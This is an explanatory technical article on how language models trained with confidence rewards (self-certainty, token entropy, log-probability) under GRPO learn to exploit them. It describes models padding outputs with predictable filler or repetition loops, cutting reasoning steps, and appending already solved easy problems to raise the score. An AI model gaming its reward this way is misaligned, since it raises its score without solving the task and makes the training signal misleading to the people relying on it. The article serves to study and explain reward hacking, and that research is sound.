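# How language models exploit confidence rewards: predictable filler, truncated reasoning and easier problems

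## Confidence as a training reward, and what counts as exploiting it

A confidence reward scores a language model's output using only the model's own probabilities, without checking whether the answer is right. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score normally comes from a known answer or a suite of tests. In 2025 several research groups used confidence instead, and their models still got better at mathematics, at least for a while. But a model can also raise its confidence score in ways that have little to do with solving the problem, such as padding its output with predictable text, skipping steps, or working on an easier problem.

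### Where the probabilities come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler draws the next token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. After "2 + 2 =", nearly all the probability is on "4", while at the start of a proof, where many openings are reasonable, it is spread over many tokens. In this literature, "confidence" means how concentrated these distributions are, and doesn't refer to feelings or to phrases like "I'm sure".

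Rewarding confidence lets a model train without answer keys. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out that human labels are expensive, and that reliable ones become harder to get as models reach or exceed expert level. Checking code requires test suites and a safe place to run them. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare the situation to an exam, where a student with no outside help attempts an answer, judges how sure it feels, and revises it. They concede that confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but say it is often the only signal available.

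Rewarding confidence only helps if confident answers are more likely to be correct. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) found some evidence that they are in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. They sampled up to 64 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and picked the most confident one. On the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, this scored 56.7%, compared with 49.1% for taking the first readable answer. A majority vote among the same 64 answers scored 63.4%. So confidence helps identify correct answers, though less than agreement between samples does.

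A confidence score that works for picking the best of 64 finished answers can still fail as a training reward. Picking an answer leaves the model unchanged, but training on the score pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

### Four formulas

Write $p_t$ for the model's distribution at step $t$, $y_t$ for the token it then produces, $T$ for the number of tokens in the output and $V$ for the vocabulary. Self-certainty, the measure Kang and colleagues proposed, is

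$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)\;=\;-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It measures how far the model is, on average, from having no idea what comes next.

Token entropy measures the spread of the distribution, and as a reward it enters with a minus sign, so that less spread earns more:

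$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Total log-probability measures how likely the model was to write exactly this output, from first token to last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

Average log-probability divides that total by $T$, and so measures how predictable the output was per token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

The names vary between papers. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the average "trajectory-level entropy" and note that they added the division by length to an earlier formula. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) print the expanded form of the KL term with its sign reversed.

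A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how the measures differ at a single step (natural logarithms throughout).

| Probabilities of the four tokens | KL from uniform | Negated entropy | Log-probability if the likeliest token comes up | If one of the others does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 | −0.36 | −2.30 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −4.61 |

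The first two measures depend on the whole distribution, whichever token the sampler drew. The log-probabilities depend only on the drawn token, so drawing an unlikely one lowers them sharply. Negated entropy can never exceed zero, and in the last row it is nearly there, while self-certainty, the KL term, has no upper bound. If the three unlikely tokens fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 each, negated entropy can barely rise, but self-certainty rises from 2.08 to about 5.5.

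### One step of training

Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024, to update the model based on the scores. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model whose probabilities go into the formula is called the scorer. They are usually the same network.

The standard example is Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, built around self-certainty. Each step takes 128 problems, and for each problem the policy writes a group of seven outputs. The scorer gives output $i$ a score $u_i$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

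$$\hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\mathrm{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

The result is the output's advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an output with a negative one. To limit the change, training caps how much any single update can reward a shift in a token's probability, and it adds a KL penalty that discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting model.

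In a group of four outputs with scores 20, 21, 22 and 25, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 100 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does shrinking the gaps a hundredfold, to 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.05. Only relative scores within the group matter, so a trick that raises confidence slightly can produce as large an update as a real difference in quality, provided the outputs' scores are otherwise close.

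This also makes a confidence reward behave differently from an answer key when the model can't solve a problem. An answer key scores each output 1 or 0. If two of seven outputs are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1.58 and the wrong ones get −0.63. If all seven are wrong, their scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Confidence scores almost never tie, so GRPO reinforces the most confident output even when all seven are wrong.

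The advantage also applies to the whole output. If an output with a positive advantage contains a good argument followed by three lines of boilerplate, the update makes both more likely.

### The result that made the idea attractive

Zhao and colleagues published Intuitor in May 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. A second run used GRPO with the correct answers and the same settings, and a third replaced the correct answer with the group's most common answer. They tested on MATH500 (500 competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and two programming benchmarks. In LiveCodeBench the model writes programs, and in CRUXEval-O it predicts what a program will output. None of the three runs had trained for either programming benchmark.

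| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.544 | 0.673 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| GRPO, correct answers | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| GRPO, most common answer | 0.636 | 0.820 | 0.086 | 0.299 |
| Intuitor, self-certainty | 0.612 | 0.792 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as matching GRPO in mathematics, which slightly overstates the result. Intuitor achieved about three quarters of the improvement that GRPO achieved with correct answers. The remaining gap on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. On GSM8K it is about 45 out of 1,319, which is less likely to be chance. Another table in the paper gives GRPO's GSM8K score as 0.836 rather than 0.826. Still, the Intuitor model improved from 54% to 61% on competition problems without seeing a correct answer during this training, and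 it did better at code than the model trained with answers.

In the same month, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, and Prabhudesai and colleagues reported similar gains using negated entropy as the only reward. Confidence rewards have stayed in use. The training framework *DE-Venus* (September 2026) offers self-certainty, token entropy and two log-probability rewards as ready-made options, with the warning that an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors.

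### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a change in the output that raises the confidence reward without making a correct answer to the problem the model was given more likely. An answer counts as correct here if it is right and a grader can find and accept it. Because a single output is either right or wrong, testing for an exploit requires comparing the rewards and the share of correct answers across large samples of outputs with and without the change. This comparison requires an answer key, although computing the reward does not.

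The term is narrower than reward hacking, which *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines as exploiting flaws in the environment or reward "without acquiring a generalizable ability to solve the intended task". Neither term requires the model to intend anything. If a few outputs in a group happen to contain a feature that raises their scores, GRPO trains the model to produce that feature more often.

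Exploitation contrasts with a real gain, in which the confidence reward and the share of correct answers rise together, as they did in runs by Prabhudesai and colleagues. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every change in the outputs contributed, because a run can improve the reasoning and add padding at the same time.

Learning the answer format is harder to classify. Benchmarks usually require the final answer in a marked box, which base models often omit. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-3B on the same MATH problems with confidence rewards, then sorted its MATH500 outputs by whether the answer and the format were right. Before training, 291 answers were right, but only 260 of those were in the right format and counted. After 20 steps, 289 were right and 288 counted, so the score rose by 28 problems while the number of right answers fell by two. An answer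 the grader can read is useful to the person who asked, so this isn't an exploit, but it isn't better reasoning either. By step 40, the number of right answers had dropped to 261 (the paper's text gives 235 because it swaps the totals for right and wrong).

This should lower one's estimate of the Intuitor result. Intuitor gained 34 problems on MATH500, and Zhang and colleagues found that the same base model was losing 31 correct answers to formatting. Much of the gain could come from better formatting, as could much of the 46-problem gain from GRPO, which used correct answers. But formatting can't fully explain the gains in every model. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a control that rewarded only correct format. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH500 score from 0.762 to 0.774, while the entropy reward raised it to 0.823. On the 30 much harder problems of the 2024 AIME, a high-school olympiad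 qualifier, the score was 0.110 before training, 0.156 with the format reward and 0.270 with the entropy reward. These models were trained on the test problems, though without the answers, so the results are evidence about adapting to a known set of problems more than about reasoning in general.

The third contrast is with a model that grows more certain of a wrong answer it reached by attempting the whole problem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the 25, the correctness of the model's preferred answer didn't change and the model just became more certain of it, which fits their theory that such rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. Where the preferred answer was wrong, the reward rose and accuracy didn't, as in exploitation, but the output stayed the same. The model still attempted the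 whole problem and made the same mistake, only with higher probability.

A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the change could be attached to a different output and have the same effect. Predictable padding could, since it raises an average-based score whether it follows a right solution or a wrong one, but a mistaken belief about one triangle could not. The distinction is less clear when training moves a model from a right answer to a wrong one to which it assigns a higher probability, as happened with one of the 25 problems. That seems better described as a bad guess than as an exploit, but this is a judgement call, and some researchers, including He and colleagues, use "reward hacking" for both.

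Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One output pairs them off, explains why each pair makes 101, and arrives at 5,050. Another writes 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 and stops. Both are complete. If the policy drifts towards the second kind because it scores higher, and is right exactly as often, the drift is an exploit under a strict reading of the definition, even though the short answer takes less compute and many readers would prefer it. Harmless padding counts as an exploit for the same reason, since in both cases the policy earns more reward without being right more often. The short solution is not truncated, because truncation means leaving out steps that the problem needs. The concern is that the same pressure towards brevity will continue once no unnecessary steps remain.

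In the opposite case, the model solves an equation and then substitutes the root back in to check it. The checking lines are easy to predict, so they may well raise the score. They change nothing when the answer was already right, so their benefit can't be judged from one such output. Over many outputs, some checks will catch a slip, which makes correct answers more likely and the change a real gain. If the model never acts on a failed check, the checks are filler, even if their arithmetic is sound. To count as a gain, the check must also concern the problem the model was given. When Zhao and colleagues scored outputs with a fixed copy of the base model, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. That would be an exploit even if every line of the addition were correct.

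## Which shortcut each confidence formula pays for

How a confidence formula combines token scores determines whether appending an already solved problem raises the overall score. Total log-probability adds the token scores, while average log-probability, token entropy and self-certainty average them. Sums and averages respond differently to length, so simple arithmetic helps predict which outputs training will favour.

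### Sums

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so each token the policy writes lowers the total log-probability or leaves it unchanged. A token with probability 0.99 lowers the total by about 0.01, and one with probability 0.37 lowers it by about 1. Deleting text therefore raises the reward, provided the remaining tokens don't become much harder to predict without it.

Taken to the extreme, this favours an output that stops immediately. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves this for a policy whose reward is the summed log-probabilities of a fixed model, assuming that the token that ends the output is at least as likely as any other next token. Stopping immediately then gives the highest reward, because every token written before stopping lowers the sum. But straight after a hard problem, a model might assign the ending token a probability of one in a million. Stopping there would give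 a reward of −13.8, and a brief answer that makes an ending natural could have a higher total. The sum therefore probably favours a very short answer more often than an empty one.

The rule also depends on the terms never being positive. *LaSeR* (2025) examines a different summed reward, the log of the ratio between a trained model's probabilities and a base model's. Its terms can be positive or negative, and across 32 solutions to one AIME problem, the sum grew with length. Summed self-certainty would also grow with length, because its terms are KL divergences, which are never negative.

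### Averages

Take an output of $n$ tokens with mean score $s$, and append $m$ tokens with mean score $f$. The new mean, and the change from the old one, are

$$\frac{ns+mf}{n+m},\qquad \frac{ns+mf}{n+m}-s=\frac{m(f-s)}{n+m}$$

The addition raises the mean whenever $f$ exceeds $s$. Removing $k$ tokens with mean score $r$ changes the mean by $k(s-r)/(n-k)$, so a deletion raises it whenever the removed part scores below $s$. Neither condition depends on whether the text is useful or correct.

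Filler raises an output's mean score only if it scores above the mean of the existing text, so more kinds of filler work on a hard problem, where the policy is unsure at many points, than on an easy one. If the existing text averages $s$ and the filler averages $f$, the largest possible gain is $f-s$. Doubling the length with filler achieves half of that gain, and quadrupling it achieves three quarters. Filler of constant quality keeps raising the score until the output reaches its length limit. The same algebra holds for any score averaged over tokens, including token entropy and self-certainty as well as log-probability, but these formulas differ in which text scores highly.

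The same dilution occurs in real solutions. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines average log-probability as a way of choosing training examples. Four large models generated 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers kept the five of 20 solutions to which Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, assigned the highest average. This favoured solutions with long reasoning steps; steps in the rejected solutions averaged about 30 tokens. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the argument could go in many directions, and its low score lowers the average less when the step is long. In one eight-token step beginning "But again", the first token scored −6.69 and the average was −2.15. In a 67-token step with the same opening, the first token scored −5.48, nearly as low, but the average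 was −0.41.

The solutions Wang, Miao and colleagues kept were shorter overall, at about 9,800 tokens against 15,400. An average is higher for outputs in which improbable tokens are rare, and these need not be long. They also found that tokens near the end of a solution were more predictable than those near the beginning. If that holds for a policy in training, continuing after the answer will often raise the average even if the extra text isn't especially empty. But their experiment only selected finished text and didn't train a model to raise the score.

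When a reward averages confidence over tokens, a model can raise it by leaving out the least predictable tokens, which tend to be the ones that steer the argument. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672. The high-entropy group included words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the low-entropy group was mostly word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas.

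Researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Making the choices less random at high-entropy tokens, where the model is least certain what comes next, hurt AIME scores much more than doing the same at the other tokens. In reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, updating only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as using all tokens on the 8B model, and better on larger models. Updating on the other 80% worked much worse. An averaged confidence reward therefore penalises the high-entropy tokens that seem to matter most.

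### One solution and three shortcuts

Suppose a complete solution has 300 tokens. Of these, 240 are routine and have a log-probability of −0.1 each, and 60 are decision tokens, where the argument could go several ways, and have a log-probability of −1.0 each. The total is −84 and the average is −0.28. These log-probabilities are invented, but the 80/20 split follows Wang, Yu and colleagues. The entropy of a distribution equals the average negative log-probability of a token drawn from it, so −1.0 is a reasonable figure for a high-entropy token.

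The first of three alternatives cuts 60 routine tokens and 40 decision tokens from the solution. The second keeps the whole solution and adds 300 tokens of almost certain text, at −0.01 each. The third keeps the whole solution and adds an easy problem with its answer, 200 tokens at −0.05 each. If the original solution and these three alternatives form one GRPO group, their advantages are as follows.

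| Output | Tokens | Total | Average | Advantage, scored by total | Advantage, scored by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solution | 300 | −84 | −0.280 | −0.37 | −1.61 |
| Cut short | 200 | −38 | −0.190 | +1.71 | +0.22 |
| Padded | 600 | −87 | −0.145 | −0.51 | +1.13 |
| Easy problem appended | 500 | −94 | −0.188 | −0.83 | +0.26 |

Only the cut version has a positive advantage when solutions are scored by total confidence. When they are scored by average confidence, all three shortcuts do, and the update lowers the probability of every token in the honest solution. If solutions were instead graded against an answer key, and the cut version were wrong but the grader accepted the other three, each of those three would get an advantage of +0.58 and the cut version would get −1.73.

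The cut raises the average because the 100 removed tokens had a mean score of −0.46, well below the original average of −0.28. Removing 100 routine tokens instead would have raised the total to −74 but lowered the average to −0.37. Using the average as the reward therefore penalises harmless trimming, which leaves every decision in place, and rewards the harmful kind.

A model can also combine shortcuts. Adding the 300 tokens of padding to the cut version gives an average of −0.082, higher than any average in the table. Answering only the easy problem instead of the set one gives an average of −0.05 and a total of −10, which beats every output in the table under either formula.

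The example's main simplification is to treat each token's score as fixed. Cutting a step from an argument may make the next line harder to predict, which would lower its score. The gain from cutting would disappear under the average if each remaining token's score fell by 0.09, and under the total if each fell by 0.23. Padding at the end does not lower the earlier tokens' scores, because it leaves the text before it unchanged.

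*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes a length effect that comes from GRPO itself. The standard update, which Zhao and colleagues also used, divides each output's advantage by its number of tokens. Short outputs therefore get a stronger push per token when they score above the group average, and long outputs get a weaker penalty per token when they score below it. In the example, each token of the padded output gets about +0.0019 and each token of the honest one −0.0054. The division weakens the push towards padding but does not reverse it.

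### Two runs with log-probability

Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with both versions of log-probability by training models on each. When the reward was total log-probability, Qwen2.5-3B's outputs shortened rapidly and its accuracy fell sharply. The researchers explain that each extra factor in a product of probabilities can only shrink the product, and that the effect is strongest for long chains of reasoning.

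With the average as the reward, the outputs grew longer, the policy quickly exploited the reward, and training became unstable. This run used Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of the 3B model, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. The smaller model was already producing repetitive text before training, so the policy had plenty of predictable filler to reinforce from the first step. Its starting score on GSM8K was only 0.002, compared with 0.673 for the 3B model.

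The same paper offers a stronger comparison between the average and self-certainty on the 1.5B model. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, yet training on it raised the model to 0.711 on GSM8K and 0.530 on MATH500. Negated entropy, a third average, drove the same model into repetition. Averaging leaves all three rewards open to padding, but how quickly a given policy will learn to pad can't be predicted from that alone. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already samples, and the formulas rank the same pieces of text differently.

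Average-based rewards can also shorten outputs. In the code study by Jin and colleagues, outputs shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under four rewards that divided by length.

### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues compared several rewards on a single model, a comparison missing from the two log-probability runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. By default, they sampled eight outputs for each of 64 problems per step, with at most 7,168 tokens per output and no KL penalty. They tuned the settings separately for each reward. To measure accuracy, they sampled 32 solutions to every problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another competition set.

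Four of the five rewards were self-certainty, negated token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole output. That last probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it ranks outputs in the same order as total log-probability. The fifth reward, majority voting, treats the group's most common answer as correct. It doesn't use token probabilities, so neither the sum rule nor the average rule applies.

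| Reward | How it combines tokens | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product | Outputs became overly brief |
| Average log-probability | Average | Repetitive text |
| Negated token entropy | Average | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Average | Gradual decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Majority voting | None; compares final answers | Gradual decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |

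The first three rows fit the arithmetic well. He et al. give the same explanation, that multiplication favours short sequences while averaging encourages the policy to pad with text it can predict. Dividing by length would probably mitigate the collapse towards brevity, as they suggest, but average log-probability already divides the logarithm of the product by length, and it failed through repetition in their comparison.

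Self-certainty held up better than the other two averages, which is harder to explain. Because it is an average, adding predictable text should raise it, and because it has no upper bound, unlike the other two, extremely predictable text could in principle raise it more. As an explanation, He and colleagues suggest that pushing each distribution away from uniform is less aggressive than maximising probability directly. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Self-certainty was also less sensitive than the other confidence rewards to the number of outputs per problem and the number of problems per update, but it improved the model less.

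The probability reward may be especially harsh within GRPO. In the four-output example, the cut version's probability is $e^{-38}$ and the honest solution's is $e^{-84}$, about $10^{20}$ times smaller. The other three outputs all score practically zero by comparison, so the cut version gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The honest solution and the one with the appended problem therefore get practically the same advantage, whereas a log-probability reward would still separate them.

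Even so, the probability reward can look good in a short run. The reward comes from *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025), which reports accuracy gains of 21.2% on MATH500 and 13.4% on AIME 2024 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for only 10 or 20 steps. Both results can be right, since a policy may improve for a few steps before brevity starts to lower its accuracy. The models also differ, and the one Li and colleagues used had already had specialised mathematics training.

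He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the size of each update, the KL penalty and the number of outputs per problem. Some of these had large effects. With majority voting, sampling 32 outputs per problem led to collapse within 180 steps, while sampling eight kept training stable for a full pass through the data. But when they combined the most stable settings in a longer run, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

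They conclude that the rise and fall may be a fundamental limitation of rewards drawn from the model itself. The long run is weaker evidence about confidence formulas than this conclusion suggests, because its setup was built around majority voting. It shows that a reward can fail without any token-level loophole, and it suggests that training on self-certainty is less likely to stay stable indefinitely. It doesn't show when self-certainty would fail or whether padding would be the cause.

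### What the sharpening theorem covers

He and colleagues use their sharpening theory to explain why these rewards work at first and then fail. Strengthening the starting model's preferences helps where they are right and hurts where they are wrong. The derivation starts from a standard result. If training maximises the expected reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, the best possible policy is

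$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y$ an output. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the formula multiplies the probability of every output with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to one. The theorem repeats this, using the current policy as the reference each time. With $\beta=1$, chosen for easy arithmetic, a majority answer that starts with 40% of the probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way to each optimum, which slows the process.

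The theorem needs two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must make at least some minimum amount of progress towards its optimum. The probability of the majority answer then converges to one, and the final policy is

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi^{(k)}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in M}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\quad\text{for } y\in M$$

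and zero for every other output. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $M$ is the set of outputs that end in its majority answer.

The researchers checked the assumptions on four MATH500 problems, with 1,024 outputs per problem to make the vote reliable. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% at the first step to at least 98.5% by step 50. This supports the theorem on those four problems. Ordinary training used only eight outputs per problem, so the most common answer could easily change by chance. It also had no KL penalty by default, although the theorem's rate of convergence depends on the strength of that penalty.

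More important for exploits, the theorem is about answers, and all outputs within $M$ keep the proportions they had in the starting model. Suppose a concise correct solution starts with a probability of 0.3, a padded one with the same answer has 0.1, and no other output has that answer. The theorem predicts that they end at 0.75 and 0.25. The padded solution is still a third as likely as the concise one, so sharpening under majority voting doesn't make padding more common relative to concise solutions. It therefore can't explain the repetition in the entropy and average log-probability runs.

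The theorem also treats each problem separately, as though training could change the probability of any output without affecting the rest, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every problem. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled outputs for 1,024 problems once, kept the majority-vote rewards fixed, and made 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as predicted, but accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero. With sharpening alone, the model would have given its initially most probable answer to each test problem, and some of those answers would presumably have been right.

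The paper sketches a proof for most of the confidence rewards, but not for self-certainty. The sketch depends on reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a more probable output always gets a higher reward. Total log-probability has this property by definition, but average log-probability violates it in exactly the cases where padding raises the reward. In the worked example, the honest solution has a total of −84 and the padded one has −87, so the honest solution is about 20 times as probable, yet its average is lower.

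With average log-probability as the reward and $\beta=0.005$, the default used by Zhao and colleagues, the gap of 0.135 between the two averages becomes 27 when divided by $\beta$. The formula for the best policy therefore multiplies the padded solution's odds against the honest one by $e^{27}$, far more than the factor of 20 in the honest solution's favour. Training to that policy would reverse the starting model's ranking of the two solutions instead of sharpening it. A real update goes only a small part of the way, and GRPO rescales the scores first, but the direction is the same.

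Sharpening describes the runs on single problems fairly well, even though their reward was average log-probability. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one, and its correctness didn't change on the rest. On the two problems that improved, the highest-scoring output was usually correct during training. On the one that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

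He and colleagues then trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-scoring output was mostly wrong, and tested it on two others. The model's answers to both test problems went from wrong to right, which they take as evidence that sharpening can carry over to unseen problems. But these were the two problems that had improved in earlier runs, so confidence was already known to favour the right answer on them. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but it is little evidence of how often this would help.

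## Padding the output with predictable filler

He and colleagues rewarded average log-probability in one run and negated token entropy in another, and both runs ended in repetitive text. Repetition is the crudest form of filler, meaning predictable text that adds nothing to the solution. When the reward is an average over tokens, adding any filler that scores above the output's current average raises the reward, so a policy can also pad its output with text that looks like ordinary writing.

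### From loops to boilerplate

*DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents, uses "text degeneration" for repetitive or generic output and for loops in which a model gets stuck. Filler takes much the same forms. In a verbatim loop, the model repeats a character, phrase or sentence, often until it reaches the length limit. The model may also use stock phrases or restate things needlessly, for example by announcing what it is about to do, rewording the question or stating its conclusion twice. In templated prose, every sentence may be new and on topic, but the text follows a standard pattern and would suit many other prompts almost as well.

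A simple search can find verbatim loops, but restatement is harder to judge because it may be padding on one problem and useful on another. Zhao and colleagues print two outputs for a problem that asks for a program to count passengers over 60. The model trained on self-certainty restated the task and listed four steps before writing its program. The model trained with correct answers wrote the same program, line for line, with no introduction, so the introduction contributed nothing on this problem. But the self-certainty model did better on the benchmark as a whole, and the researchers think its habit of planning before coding may be part of the reason.

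Another of their examples is clearer. After 30 steps of training on self-certainty, the model wrote a six-step plan in which steps five and six were identical, followed by a wrong program. Ten training steps later, its plan for the same problem had no duplicate and the program was correct. The duplicate step is clearly filler, but a single output is little evidence of how common this was.

### Why repeated text becomes easier to predict

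Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of these loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They found that GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, assigned a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

They also had the model continue 5,000 web passages using several methods, including greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. They then counted how often the continuation ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. The paper reports perplexity, which converts directly into average log-probability.

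| Text | Average log-probability | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | −3.12 | 0.22% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | −2.33 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at temperature 0.7 | −1.25 | 8.86% |
| Greedy decoding | −0.41 | 73.66% |

A reward based on average log-probability would therefore rank the greedy text first by a wide margin, although nearly three quarters of it ended in loops. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing scores lower because people avoid stating the obvious. A word that tells the reader something new is usually hard for the reader or a model to predict.

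Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback in more detail. They gave a 750-million-parameter model 1,000 sentences each from books, Wikipedia and randomly drawn tokens, repeating each sentence 100 times in a row. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable the second time they appeared than the first. Probabilities kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which suggests that a model's own most predictable sentences are especially prone to looping.

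Their explanation is that the model learns to copy. Once the text contains "the remainder is three", the safest prediction after another "the remainder is" becomes "three", and each extra copy strengthens that prediction. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) attribute loops to repetition in the training data, and they found far fewer loops when they made models attend less to repeated words during training. Back-to-back repeats of whole sentences are rare in human text, at about 0.02% in the Wikipedia collection that Xu and colleagues used, but repeated words and phrases are common. The two explanations are compatible, and a confidence reward encourages loops under either, because it depends only on how high the probabilities are.

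Because of this feedback, a long loop can raise the output's average log-probability even when a short one lowers it. Suppose the policy repeatedly appends a 20-token sentence to the 300-token solution from the earlier example, which has an average log-probability of −0.28. The sentence's tokens average −1.0 in the first copy, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.03 in the next three, and −0.01 in every later copy. These figures are invented, but they level off as the measured probabilities did. One copy lowers the output's average to −0.325. The average first exceeds the original −0.28 at the sixth copy, and it reaches −0.19 after 15 copies. If the policy instead repeats a sentence already in the solution, it avoids the low-probability first copy, and the average exceeds −0.28 from the second repeat.

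Training uses sampled outputs, and sampling seldom produced loops in GPT-2. But a confidence reward concentrates the policy's probability on fewer tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Loops should therefore become more common as training proceeds, giving GRPO more of them to reinforce.

Once loops dominate, they are hard to leave. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) examined models with parts removed to save computation, and found that the probabilities of repeated tokens quickly approached their maximum, leaving little chance of a different continuation. GRPO makes this worse. If six of seven outputs loop with equal scores and the seventh scores lower because it attempts the problem in less predictable text, each loop gets an advantage of +0.41 and the attempt gets −2.45, so the update discourages the only attempt. If all seven are identical, every advantage is zero, and only the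 KL penalty can move the policy back. That penalty is probably weak inside a loop, because the starting model also gives the next repetition a high probability.

### Two runs with an entropy reward

Zhao and colleagues tested this danger by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, using negated token entropy as the only reward. They expected a model that already repeated itself to get stuck if it was rewarded only for low entropy. The formula printed in their paper has an extra minus sign that would reward high entropy, but their description makes clear that they meant to reward low entropy. The formula also divides by the vocabulary size, which makes no difference because GRPO rescales the scores.

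After a few updates, the model repeated the same character whatever the prompt. This output gets nearly the highest possible reward, because a long run of one character keeps negated entropy near its maximum of zero at almost every step.

Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote more coherent text before training, took longer to deteriorate. Zhao and colleagues trained it twice under identical settings, once with the entropy reward and once with self-certainty, each time for two passes through the MATH problems. Accuracy peaked at a similar level in both runs. It then held steady with self-certainty but declined with entropy, while the entropy run's outputs tended to grow longer. Padding would produce both changes, but so could longer failed attempts at the problem, and accuracy and length don't show what text was added.

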